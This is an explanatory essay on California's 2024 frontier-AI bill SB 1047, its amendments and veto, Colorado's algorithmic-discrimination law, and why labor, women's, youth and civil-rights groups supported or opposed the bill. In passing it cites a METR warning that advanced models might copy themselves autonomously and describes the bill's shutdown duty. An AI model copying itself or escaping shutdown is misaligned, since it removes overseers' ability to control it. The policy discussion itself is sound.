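# How AI Ethics, Civil-Rights and Labor Advocates Regarded California's SB 1047

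## The California and Colorado bills of 2024, and two traditions of AI criticism

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill meant to prevent disasters caused by frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In May 2024, Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, a law against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful unequal treatment of, or impact on, a protected group.

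The two bills came from different concerns about AI, and people who had spent years working on one often had little respect for those working on the other. Fairness scholars, civil-rights organizations, unions, women's groups and youth groups had to decide how to respond to a California bill that did not address many of the harms AI was already causing, such as biased hiring decisions, wrongful arrests and sexual deepfakes.

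### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, based on market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, became a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar figures would rise only with inflation. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

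The developer's duties concerned "critical harms", of which there were four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- mass casualties or damage of that size from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
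- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the model did not materially contribute to it.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies the developer controlled. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

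The bill's standard throughout was "reasonable care", a familiar idea from negligence law. In judging whether a developer had met it, a court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with rival developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that negligence law already held AI developers to reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out what that meant for frontier models. Each company would design its own protocol within these broad terms.

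Several of the bill's provisions let outsiders check on the developer. From January 1, 2026, the developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state attorney general, and the company would have to report any safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones.

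The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it. Employees could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model too small to be covered, even if their employer had broken no law. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who helped assess such risks. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send the complainant monthly updates.

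CalCompute, the bill's planned public computing cluster, was the part with the most obvious appeal to people outside the AI industry. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, presented it as a way for startups, researchers and community groups to take part in developing large AI systems. The bill itself only created a 14-member consortium to draw up a framework for the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and the work would begin only if a state budget paid for it. The consortium's members would come from groups that included labor organizations, ethicists and consumer-rights advocates. The nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve the regulations on dangerous models, had seats reserved for the AI industry, open-source developers, academics, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.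 It had none reserved for labor or civil rights, although two seats had no stated qualification.

### The bill's course and its changing text

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March text, which did not yet have a dollar threshold. That version required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities, and to certify the finding under penalty of perjury. Developers that could not rule them out had to adopt safeguards, including a "kill switch". The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21.

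On August 15, while the bill was in the Assembly, Wiener announced extensive amendments, some requested by Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company that the bill would have regulated. Pluribus News quoted him as saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not everything it wanted. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* goes through the changes one by one. Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors and had reason to present the changes favorably, but his list agrees with the final text on the main points.

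| Provision | June 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Company's declaration | Certification to a state regulator, under penalty of perjury | Statement to the attorney general, with no new criminal liability |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing agency and a nine-member board |
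| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Prices | Uniform public price lists for access to covered models and computing clusters | No such rule |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions and sent to the attorney general |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Some of these changes strengthened the bill. Developers would now have to publish their protocols, audits would start two years sooner, and the rules for auditors became binding. But the changes also removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have worked only on frontier models, and the pricing rule, which had also barred developers from unlawful discrimination in setting prices or access. Brookings expected the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" to make safety work somewhat less rigorous and provide more legal certainty.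 Removing the perjury clause probably mattered little, since prosecutors seldom win perjury convictions.

The change to enforcement mattered most. The final text tied civil penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat, but the harm could be an ordinary injury or property damage, far below the level of a critical harm. The attorney general could also still seek an injunction against a violation before any harm occurred, though Calvin acknowledged that the bar is high because California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. Brookings therefore overstated the change a little when it said that the attorney general, who could previously have sued over negligent safety practices alone, could no longer sue until a critical harm was imminent or had already happened. In practice, the state would still have had much less leverage over a careless company whose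 model had not yet hurt anyone. A group that endorsed the bill in June had therefore endorsed a bill appreciably stricter than the one that reached the governor.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records the official count as 48–16, although the press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener that day gave it as 49–15. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30–9. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering where people used them.

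### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, had no threshold for computing power or training cost. It applied to any "high-risk" system, defined as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a Colorado resident. A consequential decision was one with a major effect on access to education, work, credit, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. As enacted, the bill's main duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. A developer of a high-risk system had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It had to tell its customers what kinds of data it had trained the system on, what the system's limits were, and how it had tested for and tried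 to reduce discrimination. If the developer learned that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and the system's known users.

The businesses that used these systems, which the law called deployers, owed the same reasonable care. They also had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact at least once a year, though some firms with fewer than 50 employees could skip these steps. Deployers had to tell people beforehand that an AI system would play a part in a decision about them. Anyone who received an unfavorable decision was entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so individuals could not sue under it, though they kept any rights they had under other laws. A company that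 followed the statute and the attorney general's rules started with a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care.

Suppose an employer in Denver buys a program that ranks job applicants, and the program marks women down. Colorado's law applied to both the vendor, who should have tested for the bias and documented it, and the employer, who owed a rejected applicant an explanation and an appeal. SB 1047 did not apply, because such a program is unlikely to cost $100 million to train and, even if the vendor had built it on a covered model, lost job offers are not a critical harm. Now suppose a frontier model gives someone the expert help needed to make a biological weapon. SB 1047 listed this danger first, and the developer should have tested for it before release. Colorado's law did not apply, because the model was not used to make a decision about anyone's job, loan or housing.

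Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, described the difference as one of timing. Other states' laws dealt with harmful outputs such as discrimination or misinformation, while SB 1047 dealt mainly with how companies develop a model. Both approaches could apply to the same product. For a hiring program built on a covered model, a law like California's would have imposed duties on the model's developer, and a law like Colorado's would have imposed duties on the vendor and the employer. Neither text would have released a company from the other kind of duty, and SB 1047 stated that its obligations were in addition to those in other laws.

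### AI ethics and AI safety

Two groups of researchers and advocates with separate histories stood behind the two bills. One group, AI ethics and fairness scholars, studies bias, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use. In the well-known 2018 study *Gender Shades*, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs erred far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Other scholars in this tradition have examined credit scoring, policing software and welfare systems, usually to hold a particular company or public agency accountable for what its system did to people.

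AI safety organizations are concerned mainly with severe harm from highly capable AI, or with humans losing control of it. Their researchers try to make models pursue the goals people intend, and test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Much of the early thinking concerned machines that did not yet exist, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The field drew much of its money and many of its staff from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Some effective altruists give great weight to the survival of future generations.

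By 2023 many people in each group distrusted the other. Gebru had lost her job at Google in late 2020 in a dispute over a paper she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Many ethics scholars concluded that AI companies would not tolerate criticism of their actual products. They then saw warnings about hypothetical future systems get attention from the press and governments. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors published a critical reply.

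In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics objected that these executives were warning of a distant catastrophe while their companies faced few rules on what they sold. Safety researchers often felt that the critics were dismissing a real danger because they disliked the people who had raised it. They also argued that extinction, unlike a biased system, could not be corrected after the fact.

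The two traditions were never fully separate. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 by quoting it. The letter's list of risks began with "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" and ended with human extinction.

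Unions and civil-rights organizations belong to neither tradition. A union answers to its members, whose concerns about AI include job losses, surveillance at work and, for performers, digital copies of their voices and faces. Civil-rights organizations were fighting discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and policing long before anyone used AI in these areas, and they draw on fairness research when it helps a case. Either could support, oppose or ignore a bill on catastrophic risk without taking a side in the researchers' dispute.

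## Why unions, women's groups and youth groups backed SB 1047

SB 1047 had three sponsors, outside organizations that helped Senator Wiener shape the bill and campaigned for it. Only one, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was an AI safety organization. Encode Justice was a youth group that had started out opposing the use of algorithms in the criminal courts, and Economic Security California Action campaigned against concentrated corporate power. In September 2024, after the legislature passed the bill, a performers' union, women's groups, a parents' group and more than 125 Hollywood figures wrote to ask Governor Newsom to sign it. Catastrophic risk was far from their usual work, and the bill did little about the harms they normally fought.

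### Encode Justice: from bail algorithms to frontier models

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in July 2020, while she was a high-school student in San Jose. That November, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have required courts to replace cash bail with risk-assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), research had shown that the tools encode biases based on race, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Encode Justice campaigned against the measure, and 56 percent of voters rejected it. According to *Encode Justice*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website critical of progressive groups, the organization initially focused on criminal justice and surveillance, and described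 algorithms as "tools of oppression".

The group therefore began in the fairness tradition. Revanur had also been a summer fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group concerned with rights and democratic values, according to Encode Justice's *Sneha Revanur*. By 2024 she was testifying for a bill about weapons and cyberattacks. CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* lists her appearances before legislative committees on April 2 and June 18.

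Revanur's public case for the bill was fairly general. In the press release announcing it, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), she called for government, industry and communities to coordinate more on safety, and described the bill as protection for "our generation and future generations of Californians". *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article in *The Nation*, reported that Revanur, Wiener and Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, were all far more concerned with catastrophic risk than with human extinction. The distinction mattered politically because opponents such as Representative Zoe Lofgren described the bill as an answer to "hypothetical existential risks".

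Encode Justice's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee was more specific. In the passage that the committee reproduced in its April analysis, the group argued that developers should test the largest models, secure them against theft, restrict any dangerous abilities and keep monitoring them after release. It wrote that leading companies already did much of this and that smaller firms would have no new burden. The passage does not mention discrimination or surveillance.

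Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president for political affairs, made its fullest argument in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open reply to former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats who opposed the bill in August 2024. The eight had written that legislators should deal with immediate problems such as deepfakes and misinformation. Gandhi agreed that those problems needed laws and conceded that SB 1047 did not address them. But he thought the choice was false and called for a "both/and" approach. Encode Justice, he wrote, was still working on sexual deepfakes, violations of civil liberties and the use of AI in war.

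He wanted to act early mainly because of social media. Young activists had warned for years about its effects on mental health and democracy, and Congress had done almost nothing. With AI, he wanted rules in place before the harm occurred. He also argued that catastrophic risk was no longer purely hypothetical, citing a study in which researchers modified GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into a system with basic web-hacking abilities. He pointed out that many of the top companies had already promised the White House to do the kind of testing the bill required. This suggested that the bill would not burden them much, but also that much of its effect would come from making existing promises enforceable.

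Gandhi thought the industry feared the bill's enforceability. "Liability is alien to tech," he told The Markup for *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, adding that the bill would hold AI companies to the same standards as makers of almost any other product. He also claimed a popular mandate, citing a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill. That figure was probably too high. In a poll with wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on, 62 percent were in favor and 25 percent against, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill.

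### Economic Security California Action: who owns the computers and who sets the standards

Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a national advocacy group that tries to "build economic power for all Americans". The California group's announcement of SB 1047, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), led with CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, and presented the safety rules as an addition to it. Olle argued that a few corporations dominated the AI market, and that people with brilliant ideas for science or medicine could not afford the computing power to pursue them. Public computing, in Olle's view, would let these people develop AI for purposes other than market dominance.

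In its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the group wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI business needs. They also owned businesses at other stages of the supply chain, so they could offer some competitors better prices or terms than others. A startup might, for example, have to rent computers from a company that had invested in its main rival. The early bill addressed this by requiring uniform public prices.

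This was the part of the bill that most closely matched any sponsor's usual concerns, and the August amendments deleted it. CalCompute remained only as an unfunded plan, with a report due by January 1, 2026, according to the legislative digest in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Eight business and free-market groups used this as an argument for a veto in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, saying that CalCompute had shrunk to a feasibility study and might never be built. They had other reasons too, but they were right about the text on this point.

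Some AI safety advocates shared the worry about corporate control. The March version of the bill allowed private donations to CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization that supported the bill, warned the committee that the money would probably come from the large companies the bill was meant to regulate, which could then gain influence over the project. It asked for limits on donors and a preference for public funds.

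Olle's other argument was about who should have authority over safety. In her interview with Lovely, she asked "Who decides?" and said the people making these choices could "fit in a minivan". When the Assembly passed the amended bill, she argued in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that a few technology executives and their investors should not decide "what's safe and beneficial for millions of Americans".

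The bill would have changed this only in part. Auditors, courts and public scrutiny would have constrained developers, but developers would still have written their own safety protocols and judged their own models before release. CalCompute was a computing cluster with no budget, so Olle's claim that the bill "democratizes access to AI development" through it was too strong.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the third sponsor, made the argument that best matched the bill's final text. Its parent organization's letter to the committee cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk and a warning from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had written that developers of systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 needed to check carefully that those systems could not copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm.

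### The letters to Newsom

The Verge made three of the September letters public on September 11, in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*. The best-known signatory was SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters, recording artists and other performers. AI had been a central issue in the union's 118-day strike in 2023. The settlement required studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica of them, and to pay them for it.

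In its letter, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA accurately described the bill as requiring developers to test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union wrote that it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses" because its members had suffered from sexual deepfakes and the theft of their likenesses. It called SB 1047 "a measured first step" toward protecting its members and the public. The union drew on its experience with one kind of AI harm to support rules on a very different kind, and it did not suggest that the bill would stop deepfakes.

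SAG-AFTRA sponsored two other bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836, to address digital replicas. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) reported that AB 2602 was one of the union's top priorities. Fortune (2024) explained that AB 2602 requires a contract to specify how an employer may use an AI-generated replica of a performer's voice or likeness, and requires that the performer have professional representation in the negotiation. A lawyer or a union can fill that role. AB 1836 bars commercial use of a dead performer's replica without the estate's consent. At a Senate hearing in July, the union's Los Angeles president, Jodi Long, said performers should be free to die without fear of becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet". Newsom signed both bills on September 17 at the union's headquarters.

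SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, published on September 24. The Verge counted 18 other state and federal AI bills on the union's 2024 legislative tracker, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

The National Organization for Women (NOW) is the largest feminist organization in the United States, with around 500,000 members. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote to Newsom that the disasters experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She also expected other places to copy California's standards, which would "change the world". Nunes praised Newsom's record on reproductive rights, equal pay and family leave, and reminded him that it was one reason women had voted for him. In an interview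 with The Verge, she described SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. NOW had previously supported bans on nonconsensual deepfakes.

Fund Her, a political action committee that helped elect 12 progressive women in California in 2022, was more concerned with timing. Its letter described a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late for safety rules. Its president, Valerie McGinty, did not want to be "stuck playing catch up again", as she believed had happened with social media, which in her view had harmed children in ways that were now hard to reverse.

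ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, made a similar case in a letter dated September 17. Its director wrote that parents were always reacting to threats they had not created, and that this was a rare chance to get ahead of one. The group also valued the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing, which it hoped would make AI research benefit more than "commercial interests". A youth group, a women's political committee and a parents' organization all made the comparison to social media, and all had reason to regret how slowly lawmakers had acted on it.

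Two supporters whose main concern was rights wrote jointly to Newsom on September 19. Evelina Ayrapetyan, a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Tim Friedlander, president of the voice actors' association NAVA (2024), asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013. AB 2013 required AI developers to publish documentation about their training data, which directly interested voice actors because their recordings might be in it. Ayrapetyan and Friedlander argued that the bills together would make private companies more transparent and accountable, and that lawmakers should put people's fundamental rights "at the heart of policymaking". Their letter did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or mass casualties, so a reader unfamiliar with SB 1047 would have taken the bill for a general law on corporate transparency.

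The last letter had the most famous signatories. On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians urged Newsom to sign the bill, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom...* (2024). They included Ava DuVernay, Shonda Rhimes and Pedro Pascal, along with SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. They thanked Newsom for the two replica laws and wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone".

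Of all the September letters, this one engaged most directly with catastrophic risk. Its signatories wrote that serious dangers from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction". As evidence, they cited a statement in which about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) had reported the statement two weeks earlier. The Hollywood signatories also used their political leverage, reminding Newsom that they had voted for him. Several had helped him survive a recall election in 2021.

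### Other unions, and who dissented

SAG-AFTRA explained its support more fully than any other union. Support from the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members, many of them in health care, building services and government, probably had more influence in Sacramento, but the press and the campaign mostly reported it without giving the union's reasons. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement by the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action), also listed the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the United Food and Commercial Workers, whose members work largely in grocery stores and food processing. These endorsements show that the bill had broad labor backing, but they are weak evidence that nurses' aides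 or ironworkers had come to see frontier models as a danger to public safety.

The Verge named the Latino Community Foundation, a San Francisco philanthropic network, as a powerful supporter of the bill, but the foundation's public comments at the time were about AI regulation in general. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reported on a poll of 902 Latino voters that the foundation released in September. About 80 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favored regulation to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", while 44 percent called AI a bad idea that would cost jobs. The foundation's chief executive, Julián Castro, asked for "smart regulation" and said lawmakers should consult Latinos about AI's effects. Neither the poll nor Castro's comments were specific to frontier models, though the poll gave the foundation a reason to support almost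 any reasonable AI safety law.

In the April committee list, the bill's opponents include trade associations and chambers of commerce but no unions, and its supporters include an ironworkers' council. No union signed the business coalition's veto letter either. A union could have opposed the bill quietly, or stayed out because it had other priorities, but organized labor did not publicly split over SB 1047 as Democrats in Congress and AI researchers did.

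Women's organizations split roughly along business lines. The California chapter of the National Association of Women Business Owners, NAWBO-CA (2024), asked the Assembly to vote no, arguing that the bill would expose women business owners who used AI to compliance risks. This largely misread the bill, which placed safety duties on developers of covered models and none on businesses that only used them. The association could still have worried about indirect effects, such as higher prices or fewer free models.

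### Four arguments and the text of the bill

The supporters' letters make several independent arguments. NOW argued that if AI causes a disaster, women and other vulnerable groups will suffer most. It is plausible that disasters hurt vulnerable groups most. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Black and Latino Americans died at higher rates than white Americans of the same age. But NOW offered no specific evidence about AI disasters, and the bill did not require developers to consider how a disaster would affect different groups. Its damage threshold, set in dollars, might even be easier to reach where property is expensive. NOW's argument therefore supports the bill only to the extent that the bill would have prevented disasters. If it would have, vulnerable people would have benefited without any special provision for them.

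Corporate accountability has a much firmer basis in the bill's text, which provided for audits, incident reports and civil penalties. Nunes's statement on the veto, *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, described the bill as a way of "putting Big Tech on the legal hook" for the harm it causes. That was fair up to a point, but the bill's duties all concerned critical harms, so a woman whose face appeared in a sexual deepfake could not have pointed to any duty the developer had broken. Nunes also accused Newsom of siding with companies that manipulate consumers through the information they see, a problem SB 1047 did not address.

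The whistleblower protections came closest to labor's traditional concerns. The Markup reported that they had a precedent in California's Silenced No More Act, which lets workers talk about harassment and discrimination even if they have signed nondisclosure agreements. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan helped add the protections to SB 1047 after AI company employees complained that such agreements had kept them from speaking out. Existing law mainly protected people who reported violations of the law, so it did little for those who warned of dangers that no law yet covered. SB 1047 would have filled this gap for employees worried about critical harms. An engineer who found that a model treated Black job applicants unfairly would still have had to rely on older laws.

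Supporters also valued the bill as a precedent, partly because they thought other governments would follow California. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, compared the decision facing Newsom to Governor Pat Brown's signing of a pioneering car emissions law in 1966. Wiener cited the state's 2018 privacy law, telling startup founders that opponents had predicted an exodus of companies from California and that it had not happened. These examples make it credible that other states would copy a California law, but they don't show which parts they would copy. A narrow law on catastrophe might have made it easier to pass laws on bias, or it might have let legislators feel that they had already dealt with AI.

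The groups also meant that lawmakers should act before harm occurs, as they had failed to do with social media. This part of the comparison holds, since SB 1047 required tests before release. But the August changes to enforcement made the bill that the groups praised in September less preventive than it had been in June. A more serious problem is that the harms McGinty and Gandhi attributed to social media built up slowly across millions of users. A version of SB 1047 written for social media companies in 2008 would probably have missed them, since no single event caused mass casualties or destroyed a power grid. The history of social media therefore supports early regulation in general much more than it supports regulating the disasters listed in SB 1047.

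The expert warnings fitted the bill's text best, because the experts described biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the bill listed among its critical harms. In August 2024, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They thought severe risks could emerge within years and were probable enough to justify safety tests. NOW, Fund Her and the Hollywood signatories all relied on warnings of this kind.

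Relying on experts was difficult because they disagreed. Opponents of the bill included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". (A reposted copy of The Verge's September 11 article has Wiener naming LeCun as an endorser, which is wrong.) Organizations without technical staff had to decide whom to trust. McGinty openly preferred experts "more interested in our wellbeing" to executives who were "skimping on AI safety". It is reasonable to consider motive, and LeCun worked for a company that the bill might have regulated. But we can't tell from an expert's motives how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, and some of the warnings also came from people paid by AI companies.

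### How the alliance came together

Because the bill did not match the groups' usual concerns, some observers looked for other motives. The Verge suggested that the organizations saw "strategic value" in joining the coalition while pursuing their own issues through other bills. On this reading, supporting SB 1047 would strengthen the case for regulating technology companies in general and earn goodwill among allies. Speaking for NOW, Nunes came close to confirming this when she called the bill part of a broader project.

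Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, was harsher. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk and would support anything that "hurts AI". Some evidence supports him. The comedian Adam Conover, in a video endorsing the bill, called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff", though he added that the industry's billionaires were causing real risks. In an appeal reported by the Daily Dot, the actor Mark Ruffalo spoke of terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes, although SB 1047 dealt only with the first. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, also said SAG-AFTRA's letter read as if the union would back almost any bill against AI.

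But Ball's description does not fit everyone. The actor Sean Astin, a member of the union's national board, sent Newsom a detailed letter arguing that SB 1047 was still needed because no other bill regulated the largest language models and computing clusters. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another prominent supporter, had long been involved in effective altruism, according to Astral Codex Ten. A person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that a signatory had written the Hollywood letter and that many had read the whole bill. This person was anonymous and had an interest in making the campaign look spontaneous, so the account deserves only modest weight.

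The timing of SAG-AFTRA's support is better evidence of its motives. When the union wrote its letter, its two replica bills were still waiting for Newsom's signature. A union that cared only about replicas had little reason to press him then on another bill he might not want. A week after he signed the replica bills, when the union had nothing more to win on them, its president, chief negotiator and 12 national board members signed the Hollywood letter. This timing counts against a simple trade of favors. It fits sincere fear of catastrophe and general distrust of AI companies equally well, and many signatories probably felt some of both.

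The sponsors' alliance looks more like a bargain. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose account is based partly on anonymous sources in the campaign, AI safety advocates briefed Wiener on AI risk, while Economic Security Project Action came up with CalCompute. "Apparently someone made some kind of deal," the account says, and the two wish lists became one bill. This is hearsay, but the sponsors' letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee are consistent with it. The Center for AI Safety wrote about dangerous capabilities, and Economic Security California Action about market concentration and prices. If there was a deal, the economic group gained little from it, since the August amendments removed the pricing rule and CalCompute had no funding, but it kept campaigning. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024),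 Olle regretted losing both the safety rules and the access to technology.

Wiener and the sponsors then publicized the wider coalition. He held a virtual press conference with NOW, youth groups and doctors on the day Newsom signed the replica bills, according to NOW's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*. Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, collected more than 7,000 signatures for the bill, and the sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office that month.

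The person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that some of the Hollywood supporters felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare, so that the public would think he had dealt with their concerns when he vetoed the "big one", SB 1047. Others still trusted him to sign it. Newsom signed AB 2013, the training-data bill, on September 28, and vetoed SB 1047 the next day.

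## The objection that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

While unions and women's groups were asking Newsom to sign SB 1047, several prominent opponents complained that the bill ignored bias, deepfakes and job losses. They were borrowing from the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on catastrophic risk draws attention, money or law away from present harms. Fairness scholars had developed this argument in 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill. Most of the best-known people who used it against SB 1047 were not fairness scholars, and they often wanted different things from lawmakers than those scholars did.

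### The argument in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind Gebru's dispute with Google. In it, Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major warned that language models string words together without understanding them and absorb the prejudices of the text they learn from. The four did not welcome the citation, and replied on March 31 through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google.

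The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations. The authors wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quoted their list of more pressing dangers: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the measures in the pause letter but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

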